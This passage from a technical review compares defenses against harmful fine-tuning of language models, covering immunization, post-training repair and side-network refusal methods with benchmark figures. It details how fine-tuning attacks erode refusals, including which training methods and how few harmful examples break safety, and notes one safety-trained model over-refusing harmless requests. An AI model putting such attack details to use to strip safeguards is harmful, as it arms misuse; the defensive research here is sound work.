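2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how badly the safeguard has suffered in the copy, and compute the gradient that would repair it.
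4. Apply that gradient to the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

Step 4 involves a shortcut. Tracing exactly how a change in the original would affect the copy 64 steps later takes a great deal of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters and uses the copy's gradient as it stands. The full objective is

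minimize over w: λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(w)) + λ_retain · L_retain(w).

The average is over the simulated attacks, and attack(w) is the model after one of them. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. L_retain combines the loss on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the model's representations of that text away from their original values. The two λs set the balance between L_TR and L_retain.

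For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried raising the harmful loss, as in the simplified formula. The model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered after that. To block knowledge useful for building weapons, they therefore maximized entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability. This eventually impeded the attacker at every step of the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a different loss that trains the model to prefer a refusal to a compliant answer.

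TAR did far better on weapons knowledge than on refusals. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other methods. To test refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues measured how often jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a public test set, succeeded after fine-tuning. The average was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% with TAR, which is an improvement but still far from safe.

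### Making a successful attack useless

CTRAP, a later method, uses the same kind of simulated step to train the model so that moving it in the harmful direction also destroys its general abilities, which an attacker wants to keep while removing its refusals. In the worked example, a developer using CTRAP would care less about the harmful loss of 2.2 after the step than about the model's performance on ordinary text, which should be poor. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this collapse, whereas CTRAP is designed to cause it, but only after harmful fine-tuning.

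Making the model get worse as harmful training continues is a clever defense against a determined attacker, who could otherwise simply keep training. But if a few harmful examples were enough to trigger the collapse, a customer who included them by accident would get back a broken model. If it took many, an attacker could stay below that number. A provider would have to choose a threshold without knowing what share of the uploaded examples was harmful.

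### Better safety data and a narrower target

These methods all change how the model trains, but the safety examples it trains on may matter just as much. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 safety examples in most of their Booster experiments. In one experiment they used only 500, and at a harmful ratio of 10%, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3% to 26.6%. Vaccine's rose from 28.3% to 60.2%, which is much worse than ordinary safety training on the full 5,000.

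The type of safety example seems to matter too. The Vaccine experiments used BeaverTails' own safe answers as safety data, and a model with ordinary safety training had a harmful score of 48.6% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The Booster experiments used a version of the data built around refusals, and the equivalent score was 1.3%. The two setups differed in other ways, but the safety data probably accounts for much of such a large gap.

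Pharmacist, from 2025, ranks a pool of safety examples so that the developer can train on the most useful ones. It doesn't change the training objective, so a developer could combine it with Vaccine or Booster. Using a smaller dataset would also reduce the compute needed for immunization, but the selection could drop examples covering a rare kind of harm.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues against protecting the whole model, because large models contain so much redundancy that an attacker blocked from one internal route can train the model to use another. Its method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, constrains only the last step before the model produces a word, which every route must pass through. For dangerous questions, it ties the result of that step to the original model's safe response. One such question was reportedly enough to keep the model safe while it still performed ordinary tasks.

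Regularization is promising, but it may not be immunization in the strict sense, because it usually means adding a penalty during training. If the penalty has to stay on while the model trains on the customer's data, only a provider that runs the fine-tuning can enforce it, and someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### Guessing the attack in advance

Most immunization methods need harmful examples. Getting them is a minor difficulty for ordinary harms, because public collections exist. Booster also needs few of them. Its harmful score was 5.1% with 50 examples, about the same as with 5,000, but with 20 it was 54.0%, worse than with no defense. RepNoise is more demanding because it needs paired safe and unsafe answers. Vaccine needs no harmful examples, although Huang and colleagues later suggested that safety data alone may not be enough to counter the attack.

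Even with enough examples, the developer may not have the right ones. In the Booster experiments, the attacker's examples differed from the developer's, but both came from the same distribution. The developer also has to guess how the attacker will train, and Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less reliable against some methods and learning rates that its training had not included.

Immunization can also fail if its settings are poorly chosen. When Huang and colleagues raised Booster's simulated step length α from 0.1 to 0.5, the harmful score rose from 8.3% to 72.4%. Raising λ to 100 gave 77.2%. Both models were far less safe than one with ordinary safety training. A developer can catch such failures by attacking its own model before release, but it has to repeat the immunization each time it tries new settings.

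### Computing cost

The one-off compute required varies widely between methods. In the Booster comparison, Vaccine took 1.06 hours, roughly twice as long as ordinary safety training, and RepNoise took 2.69 hours, roughly five times as long. RepNoise also needed 72 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 49 for ordinary training and 58 for Booster.

Reports of Vaccine's memory use conflict. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) criticizes Vaccine for significant memory overhead, because it stores a disturbance for every layer, and proposes disturbing only selected layers. Huang and colleagues measured an increase of only 0.12 gigabytes over ordinary training on Llama2-7B. But the total still exceeded 38 gigabytes, too much for most consumer graphics cards, so the targeted version may help small developers even if Vaccine adds little memory use.

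TAR takes much more computation. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the main loop 750 times, with simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps. Even with one attack per round, running each attack separately would take 48,000 steps, although they used a shortcut to reduce the work.

Developers must immunize each new model, and companies replace their models often, though advocates can reply that even a large amount of extra compute is small compared with pretraining. These experiments also immunize models during supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Commercial safety training is much larger and often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Huang and colleagues list the difficulty of extending Vaccine to RLHF as a limitation.

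### Loss of general ability

If immunization made a model less capable, every customer would get a worse model to guard against a few of them. This is a serious problem with TAR. Across three kinds of weapons knowledge, it lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The version for refusals lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and ability, and few companies would accept a loss of that size in a commercial model.

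The other methods look much better. RepNoise lowered scores on standard benchmarks by at most two percentage points, and the model learned new harmless tasks as well as before. Vaccine lowered accuracy on the customer's task by up to 1.8 points.

Booster even improved accuracy in some tests. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the Booster model classified 92.9% correctly, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model had learned to refuse so thoroughly that it also refused harmless requests. These scores cover only the task the customer trained the model for, so they don't show whether immunization weakened its other abilities.

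### Protection that can't change after release

A provider can replace a weak filter, but a developer that finds a gap in an immunized open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and attackers can try again as often as they like.

Longer fine-tuning can also weaken immunization. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3% with 1,000 examples to 50.9% with 2,500. The undefended model reached 75.3%, so some protection remained, but most of it was gone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a higher proportion of harmful data also makes immunization methods in general less effective.

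Harmless fine-tuning may also weaken the protection. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on five harmless tasks, then attacked each resulting model with 1,000 harmful examples. Four of the models stayed about as resistant as before. After fine-tuning on the fifth task, which used the CACAPO dataset, the average harmfulness score reached 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the same attack came before the harmless fine-tuning.

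Advocates answer that immunization only has to make an attack expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning, because anyone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining could build an unprotected model anyway. This is reasonable, but the budget they assume is far below that level, and going from 1,000 to 2,500 examples costs an attacker very little. They also found that they could patch particular weaknesses in TAR once they knew about them, but a patch protects only the next version of the model.

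## The case for repairing the model afterwards

A developer who immunizes a model has to guess how other people will train it. Repair happens after that training, when the provider has the damaged model and can measure how unsafe it has become.

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Antidote* for repairing the model after fine-tuning because some customers' tasks require a high learning rate or many passes over the data. Both weakened the four earlier defenses they tested. A repair method works on the fine-tuned parameters, so the provider can apply it without knowing which examples or settings damaged the safety training.

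Because repair comes last, the provider can also test the exact model it is about to deploy. If the model fails the safety test, a provider with a repair method can restore some safety, test again and try a stronger repair if the first is too weak, whereas Azure can only block the model. Nguyen and colleagues, whose own defense acts at other stages, grant that repair gives the provider more control over the safety of the models it releases. Many repair methods also work on a model a company has downloaded from a stranger, when it is too late to filter the data.

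*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes one repair method as treating fine-tuning as reversible damage. An experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, gives this idea some support. They added random noise to the parameters of a model after harmful fine-tuning. The harmful score fell, and more noise lowered it further. But the strongest noise also cut accuracy on the customer's task to 0.7%. The model may have been producing nonsense, which a judge is unlikely to mark as harmful, so the lower score doesn't prove that the model had started refusing harmful requests again.

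### Adding a safety vector

RESTA, from 2024, treats safety as a direction in the space of the model's parameters:

1. Take the safety-trained model, w_base, and fine-tune a copy on harmful data until it is unsafe. Call the result w_unsafe.
2. Subtract one from the other: v = w_base − w_unsafe. This safety vector points from the unsafe model back to the safe one.
3. Add the vector to any customer's model: w_repaired = w_user + λv, where λ sets the strength of the repair.

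The provider needs its own harmful data for step 1 but nothing from the customer. The method assumes that changes to the same starting model are roughly additive, so that adding v restores safety and leaves the customer's changes in place.

Suppose one parameter is 1.0 in the safe model and 0.4 in the unsafe copy, so v = 0.6. If a customer's data moved it to 0.5, adding v with λ = 1 gives 1.1, close to the original. If a longer attack moved it to −0.8, the same repair gives only −0.2.

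In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested RESTA with λ = 1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the safety rate, the share of answers to harmful questions that a moderation model judged safe. RESTA brought the safety rate to 99% after an attack with 100 harmful examples, but only to 15% after an attack with 500 examples and 8% after one with 1,000. The three attacks used different datasets, so the number of examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

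A larger λ helps against a strong attack but damages other customers' models. Li and colleagues applied the same λ to a malicious customer's model and to the model of a benign customer who wanted dialogue summaries. As they raised λ, the safety rate of the malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the benign customer's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. RESTA doesn't take the customer's data as an input, but the right λ still depends on how that data changed the model.

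### Projecting the customer's update

Safe LoRA, also from 2024, uses a similar difference between aligned and unaligned weights to filter the customer's update, rather than adding that difference to the model. It keeps only the part of the update that lies along the difference.

A model with only two parameters shows the geometry. Let the unaligned weights be (1, 1) and the aligned weights (4, 5). The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose fine-tuning adds the update u = (5, 0). Its projection onto v is

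(u · v / v · v) v = (15 / 25) × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4).

The provider replaces u with this projection, so the repaired weights are (5.8, 7.4) instead of the (9, 5) that fine-tuning alone would give. The discarded part of u, (3.2, −2.4), is at right angles to v. In a real layer, the difference is a large matrix that covers many directions, so the projection can keep more of the update.

The example also shows two weaknesses. The discarded part of the update may contain what the model learned about the customer's task. And the projection keeps movement along v in either direction, so it would leave an update of (−3, −4) unchanged, even though that update takes the weights back to the unaligned model. Safe LoRA therefore relies on most of the damage lying off the line along v.

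In tests by Li and colleagues, Safe LoRA did badly against purely harmful data, with safety rates of 8% to 23% on the Llama model. On mixtures of harmful and task data, its safety rates rose to 83% to 93%, but in one mixture the summary score dropped from 47% to 8%. Safe Delta, another projection method, showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that mixed training moves the parameters further, so Safe Delta suppresses more of the update, including changes the customer wanted.

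### Deleting harmful parameters

Antidote removes individual parameters. After fine-tuning, the provider runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and gives each parameter w_j a score:

score_j = average over the examples of |w_j| · ‖x_j‖,

where x_j is the input that the parameter multiplies. A parameter of −0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2.0, while a parameter of 1.5 with an input of size 0.2 scores 0.3. The second is larger, but it contributes less to the model's output on these examples. The provider sets the highest-scoring share of the parameters to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

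Huang and colleagues used 2,000 harmful examples, different from the attacker's, and deleted 20% of the parameters in most tests. For the mathematics task GSM8K they deleted only 5%, presumably because deletion harms performance more in mathematics than in other tasks.

In tests with film reviews, Antidote lowered the BeaverTails moderation model's harmful score from 73.5% to 60.9%, averaged over five proportions of harmful data, and reduced accuracy by about two points. The score after repair was 61.2% when 5% of the data was harmful and 64.5% when half of it was. These similar scores fit the claim that repair doesn't require knowledge of the attack, but the repair was weak, since the model still answered most harmful questions.

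The scoring rule may be part of the problem. It picks out parameters that matter for harmful text, even if they matter just as much for ordinary text. For example, a parameter that helps the model write grammatical English would score highly.

### Preparing the correction during training

Panacea searches for a better change than random noise. The provider looks for this correction while the model trains on the customer's data, then applies it at the end. As before, h(w) is the loss on harmful examples, and g(w) is the loss on everything the customer uploaded. The objective is

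maximize over w: λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w), where ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖.

The correction ε is a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of g on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the gradient of h on a batch of the provider's harmful data, and from it the correction ε.
3. Compute the gradient of h again at w + ε.
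4. Update w to lower g and to increase the amount by which ε raises h.

After the last round, the provider adds the final ε to the parameters.

For a small ρ, the bracketed term is about ρ times the steepness of the harmful loss. Booster tries to flatten this loss so that an attacker's step has little effect, whereas Panacea makes it steep so that the provider's own last step has a large effect.

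Wang and colleagues report average harmful scores up to 21.2% lower than with ordinary safety training, and fine-tuning accuracy 0.4% higher. The final correction produced most of the gain, since on its own it lowered harmful scores by up to 23.2%. They acknowledge that an earlier method, Security Vectors, is based on a similar idea. It gathers harmful knowledge into a removable component before the customer's training begins.

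Panacea lacks one of the advantages of repair. It can't be used on a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned, because the provider has to run the fine-tuning itself with a modified procedure.

### A second round of safety training

A more obvious repair is to briefly retrain the model to refuse. OneShot, from 2026, uses only one safety example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a refusal. Li and colleagues found that this added 15 seconds to each job. On the Llama model, the repair raised the safety rate to 100% after the smallest attack, 67% after the middle one and 13% after the largest.

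In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied damage and repair by training much more broadly. They attacked four models with 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, with each question paired with an unsafe answer and a refusal. They used six fine-tuning methods.

Four of these methods train the model to imitate the given answers. LoRA was described earlier, and QLoRA applies it to a compressed copy of the model to save memory. AdaLoRA gives more trainable numbers to the parts of the model where they matter most, and IA3 trains only a few vectors that rescale the model's internal signals.

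The other two learn from pairs of answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) minimizes

−log σ(β[log(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))]),

where y_c is the preferred answer, y_r the rejected one, π the current model's probability for an answer and π_ref the probability before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scale factor. Training thus makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines a preference term with direct imitation of the preferred answer. An attacker prefers the unsafe answer and a defender the safe one.

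The unsafety score in the table is the percentage of answers to 1,900 harmful questions that at least two of three judge models marked as unsafe. Their majority verdicts matched human labels for 84% of the 200 answers checked.

| Model | Before attack | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 74 | 68 | 76 | 52 | 41 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 78 | 76 | 73 | 56 | 60 | 77 |
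| GLM-4-9B | 25 | 75 | 64 | 49 | 34 | 43 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 80 |

ORPO did the most damage on average and was the only one of the six methods that broke Gemma. LoRA needed the least data. Thirteen examples, one per category, were enough to break every model except Gemma. Training all the parameters was less effective against Gemma than ORPO, with a score of 51%, so the training objective mattered more for Gemma than the number of parameters trained.

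Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama and Gemma models, testing each of the six methods on models damaged by each of the six. They mainly used 950 examples from safe-rlhf, a public safety dataset. DPO, one of the weakest attacks, was the best repair overall, although it did less well on Llama models damaged by LoRA or QLoRA. It also reduced Llama's general ability more than the other repairs did.

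The difference in the training data may explain why the best attack method was not the best repair method. The refusals in the attack data follow a fixed pattern, so a method that imitates the unsafe answers can easily overwrite them. The safe answers in the repair data vary much more. Zhang and colleagues think that imitation learns the wording of these answers, while DPO learns the preference for safety behind them. When they decoded Gemma's intermediate layers on one harmful question, the ORPO-trained model had replaced words of apology with harmful ones, while the DPO-trained model had only become hesitant. This result fits their account of the attacks, but it comes from a single question and does not test repair directly.

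### When repair makes a model less safe

Some repairs raised the unsafety score. This happened with the two least damaged Llama models, those attacked with IA3 and DPO. It also happened when Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO to repair Gemma models that had resisted the attack. A provider that repaired every customer's model as a precaution could therefore make some of the safe ones less safe.

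A plausible explanation is that the preferred answers in the repair data only have to be safer than the rejected ones, so they may still engage with harmful questions. Imitating such answers would make a model that refuses 98% of the time less safe. Choi and colleagues' finding that examples labeled benign can still damage safety is consistent with this explanation.

The choice of data also mattered for badly damaged models. On Llama models attacked using LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA, repair with 500 examples from another public dataset, hh-rlhf, lowered the unsafety score by at most 20 points, whether the repair used LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or IA3. LoRA repair with this dataset also cut one model's average score on general benchmarks from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model following instructions less well.

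Researchers also attacked and repaired the same Llama model five times in a row, using ORPO throughout. With safe-rlhf, each repair worked, but over the rounds the score after repair rose gradually and the score after attack fell gradually. The same happened when they repaired the model with the attacker's own dataset, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Even a defender who knew exactly what the attacker had used therefore could not fully reverse the damage.

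### Learning a patch from simulated damage

TRACE trains a correction in advance and adds it to each customer's model, much as RESTA does. RESTA derives its vector from one unsafe model, whereas TRACE exposes its patch to a model at many degrees of damage. The provider alternates two steps:

1. Switch the patch off and fine-tune the model a little on harmful and ordinary data, so that it becomes less safe.
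2. Freeze the model, switch the patch on and train only the patch, using refusals and ordinary data.

As the model deteriorates, the patch has to keep restoring its refusals without making its other answers worse. The patch is a LoRA correction, although the customers' fine-tuning in these tests changed all the parameters.

TRACE had by far the best results of any repair in the study. It reached a safety rate of 100% after all six purely harmful attacks, on a Llama and a Qwen model, and at least 94% after six mixed attacks. Task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. The safety rate was 16% when Li and colleagues trained the patch only on the undamaged model, and 9% when they trained it only on the final damaged one. When they left ordinary data out of either step, the patched model repeated the same tokens and scored about as well as guessing on a general knowledge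 test.

The size of the improvement depends on the judge, though. The moderation models classified at most 18% of the answers from purely attacked models as safe. In a second evaluation, with GPT-5.6-Luna as judge, unrepaired models refused 23% to 58% of harmful requests, and TRACE raised this to between 94% and 100%.

TRACE also used the same refusal sentence for every harmful question in training. Li and colleagues say they restored the right behavior for clearly harmful and clearly benign requests, but not the original model's judgment on borderline ones, which would matter to a customer who handles medical or legal questions.

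### Restoring the refusal direction

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on research into how models represent refusal. Averaging a model's internal activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless prompts gives a direction r. Adding r to the activations makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

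Their method, SPECTRA, takes r from the original safety-trained model and builds it into the weights of the fine-tuned one:

1. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the few directions in which a layer's output varies most. Let Π be the projection onto them.
2. Change the layer's weights from W to W + α r rᵀ Π W, where α sets the strength.

For an input that used to produce the output h, the layer now produces h + βr, where β = α(r · Πh). If r · Πh is 4 for a harmful prompt and 0.2 for a harmless one, then α = 0.5 adds 2 units of the refusal direction to the harmful prompt's output and only 0.1 to the harmless one's, so the correction mainly affects the prompts that need it.

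Chhabra and colleagues tested repair on five public models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The success rate of harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0% for a finance version of Gemma, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a finance version of Llama 2. Scores on specialist-subject tests changed by −2.2 to +3.3 points, and the largest loss on a general test was 5 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points.

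These models had lost safety through specialist training, not a deliberate attack, and the medical version of Llama 2 had lost about a quarter of its refusal signal. Because β depends on a refusal signal that is already present, an attack that removed nearly all of it would leave SPECTRA with little to amplify.

### Refusing from outside the model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the customer's fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a small side network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether a prompt is harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

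Training a side network for every customer would be slow, so a second network generates the side network's weights. It takes the model's average activations on 50 ordinary prompts and produces a side network suited to that model in a single pass. Aliev and colleagues trained this generator on 18 fine-tuned models and tested it on others fine-tuned on different tasks.

On Llama-3-8B, average accuracy over 12 tasks fell from 69.3% to 68.5%, and the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts fell from 22.4% to 0.1%. On Qwen2-7B, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.8%. Some tasks lost more accuracy than others. On a news classification task, the Llama model dropped from 94.1% to 90.6%, probably because the side network refused some harmless articles.

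HyperSafe may not count as repair, because it leaves the model behind the side network as unsafe as before. The protection therefore lasts only while the provider controls what reaches the model.

### Time and task accuracy

Huang and colleagues objected in their survey that repeating the full safety training after every fine-tuning job takes too much computation. In the Booster experiments, it took more than five times as long as the fine-tuning itself. Light repairs need much less computation. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed attack combined 500 harmful examples with GSM8K.

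| Repair | Safety rate, 500 harmful examples only | Safety rate, mixed attack | GSM8K accuracy, mixed attack | Seconds per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 40% | – |
| RESTA | 15% | 21% | 43% | 6.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 8% | 92% | 33% | 123.1 |
| Safe Delta | 12% | 98% | 2% | 26.9 |
| OneShot | 67% | 33% | 40% | 15.0 |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |

TRACE also needs about 21 minutes of preparation for each base model, or just over a second per job when spread over 1,000 jobs. The times come from eight powerful GPUs and exclude loading and saving the model. EnchTable, a method related to RESTA, was slower, at 430 seconds per job. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes saving more time by repairing the model during quantization, a compression step that many providers already apply before deployment.

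The survey's other objection, that renewed safety training reduces performance on the customer's task, is harder to dismiss. Safe Delta nearly eliminated the mathematical ability it was supposed to preserve. OneShot cut accuracy on a database-query task from 81% to 19%, although it looks harmless in the table. When Aliev and colleagues tested OneShot on Llama-3-8B, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%, and accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Both groups were testing a rival's method and may not have found its best settings.

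TRACE, SPECTRA and HyperSafe avoid losses on this scale, at least in the papers that introduced them. A provider using one of the older methods would do better to set the repair strength separately for each model, testing its refusals and its accuracy on examples held back from the customer's data. That takes more time per job, and the customer must supply enough examples to set some aside for testing.

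## Results when defenses from different stages face the same attack

Most of the methods described so far look good in the paper that introduced them. A provider choosing between a filter, an immunized model and a repair needs to know how they compare on the same uploaded data. Few researchers have tested this, and their results disagree, partly because modest changes to the attack can change which defense does best.

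### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For a fair comparison, researchers should start every defense from the same pretrained model and give it the same safety examples. They should also use the same upload, including its size, harmful ratio and source of harmful examples, with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. The same judge should then score answers to the same test questions, and researchers should report task accuracy alongside the harmful score.

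Published experiments rarely test defenses from different stages against the same attack. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 defenses from the previous year and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets not used for any other method.

Matching the main settings isn't enough either. The table shows harmful scores from three papers that all fine-tuned Llama2-7B on SST2 film reviews with 10% harmful data and used the BeaverTails moderation model as judge.

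| Where the test appeared | No defense | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster paper | 33.7% | 28.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Antidote paper | 79.0% | 80.0% | 79.5% | – | 61.2% | – |
| Panacea paper | 55.5% | 53.8% | 61.5% | 49.5% | 43.5% | 32.2% |

Antidote had a lower, and thus better, score than Booster when the two methods faced the same attack in the Panacea paper. Booster's 8.3% and Antidote's 61.2% are therefore not evidence that immunization is far better than repair. The undefended models' scores differ by up to 45 points, so the attacks were clearly not equally strong. The Antidote experiments used an upload of 5,000 examples and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, whereas the Panacea experiments used 1,000 examples and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The safety examples also differed.

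Results from different papers are still hard to compare after subtracting the undefended score. Booster, for example, lowered the harmful score by 25.4 points in its own paper and by 6.0 in the Panacea paper.

### A test by outsiders

SafeTuneBed is a toolkit that can run defenses from different stages on the same data and score them the same way. Hossain and colleagues used it to test only defenses that others had invented, so they had less reason to favor one of them.

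They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, on seven tasks: film reviews, news topics, school mathematics, dialogue summaries, database queries and two sets of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. For each task, they tested uploads in which 0%, 5% or 30% of the examples were harmful, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

One study compared plain LoRA fine-tuning with two defenses, Vaccine and Lisa. Lisa works during fine-tuning, alternating between the customer's task and safety training. The study measured attack success as the share of answers to AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, that contained no refusal phrase. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, the attack success rate was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with either Vaccine or plain LoRA. GPT-4o-mini also rated answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Lisa averaged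 2.01, Vaccine 3.28 and plain LoRA 3.53.

With benign data the order was different. Plain LoRA and Vaccine had attack success rates of 12% to 25%, depending on the task, while Lisa's reached 39%. A provider whose customers are nearly all honest might therefore do better without Lisa. Hossain and colleagues don't explain this result. Lisa keeps training on safety examples throughout fine-tuning, so the result may be related to Zhang and colleagues' finding that more safety training can make an already safe model less safe.

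The test may be unfair to Vaccine, though. Hossain and colleagues set the size of its simulated disturbance, ρ, to 0.1. In the original Vaccine experiments, protection improved as ρ rose from 0.01 to 10, so 0.1 is probably a weak setting. They also trained LoRA corrections for seven kinds of matrix in the Vaccine runs and only two in the others. Because they started from Meta's chat model, they could apply Vaccine only on top of safety training that Meta had already done without it.

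The test also gives little evidence of whether the models learned the customer's task. Hossain and colleagues report scores on MMLU (a set of exam questions) and MT-Bench, which measure general ability. These defenses did little harm to it. Both scores stayed nearly constant, with MMLU accuracy at about 46% for plain LoRA and Lisa and never below 44% for Vaccine.

Hossain and colleagues list one repair method, Safe LoRA, among the defenses, but they give no score for it in their discussion of the results. Wang and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on the same chat model in the Panacea experiments, where it barely lowered the harmful score, from 47.2% to 46.8%. The score was 37.3% with Antidote and 35.7% with Panacea.

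### Immunization and repair as the harmful ratio rises

The Panacea paper has the most useful comparison of immunization with repair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K math problems, and tested three immunization methods and two repair methods at five ratios of harmful data. The table shows each method's harmful scores and its average GSM8K accuracy across the five ratios.

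| Defense | p = 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 56.2% | 67.0% | 15.8% |
| Vaccine (immunization) | 2.3% | 15.6% | 25.4% | 40.3% | 55.2% | 13.6% |
| RepNoise (immunization) | 2.7% | 22.2% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Booster (immunization) | 4.6% | 21.0% | 42.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% | 17.3% |
| Antidote (repair) | 2.3% | 14.0% | 27.2% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
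| Panacea (repair) | 1.8% | 9.9% | 20.1% | 29.1% | 34.8% | 16.2% |

Panacea had the lowest score at every ratio, but it was Wang and colleagues' own new method. They had less at stake in the comparison between Antidote and the immunization methods, so that comparison is more informative. Antidote and Vaccine did about equally well up to p = 10%. Vaccine was 1.8 points ahead at 10%, but with 1,000 test questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. At 20%, Antidote was almost 19 points ahead of RepNoise, the best immunization method, and Booster did slightly worse than no defense.

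This fits the earlier evidence that immunization wears out as harmful training continues, whereas Antidote acts only after training has finished.

The advantage of repair is less clear on other tasks. At p = 10% on AGNEWS, a set of news articles to sort by topic, Booster had a harmful score of 46.5% and Antidote 47.5%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Antidote had a lower harmful score than Booster (19.4% versus 21.9%). But Antidote cut performance on the task from 46.2% to 33.0%, while Booster scored 45.2%. A provider that wanted a useful assistant would probably choose Booster for that task.

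The older Antidote experiments, from 2024, show a sharper reversal. With no harmful data, the undefended model had a harmful score of 52.3%. The immunization methods RepNoise and Vaccine lowered it to 42.4% and 44.8%, while Antidote, a repair method, left it about the same at 52.9%. With just 5% harmful data, RepNoise and Vaccine rose to about 80%, slightly worse than no defense, while Antidote scored 61.2%. Lisa was slightly better than Antidote at 5%, scoring 60.9%, but worse at 50% harmful data, where it scored 72.1% and Antidote 64.5%.

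These results suggest that repair holds up better under heavy attack, but both comparisons come from papers that introduced a repair method. Even the better scores in the Antidote experiments were poor.

### Why the order changes with the harmful ratio

The order also changes among defenses that act at the same stage. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SafeGrad with four other methods that work during fine-tuning or rely on a special prompt when the model answers, using Gemma-3-4B and 1,000 examples based on film reviews. With 5% harmful data, SafeInstr, which mixes refusals into the upload, had the lowest harmful score at 3.1%, compared with 3.3% for SafeGrad and 13.1% for Lisa. With 25% harmful data, SafeInstr's score rose to 37.5% and Lisa's to 44.5%, while SafeGrad's rose only to 4.2%.

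Yi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gradients of two losses, one on the customer's data and one on the provider's safety data. They measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. When the cosine is negative, a training step that lowers the loss on the customer's data tends to raise the safety loss. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when 25% of the customer's data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

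SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with safety. If g_user is the customer's gradient and g_safe the safety gradient, and their product g_user · g_safe is negative, SafeGrad replaces g_user with

g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe.

Suppose the user's gradient is g_user = (3, −1) and the safety gradient is g_safe = (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, which means they conflict, so SafeGrad changes the user's gradient to (3, 0), which no longer works against the safety gradient. SafeInstr and Lisa leave the conflict in place and rely on the safety examples to outweigh it, which becomes harder as the share of harmful examples rises. The cosines between the two gradients are small, but the effect of the conflict accumulates over many steps.

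### Learning rate and number of passes

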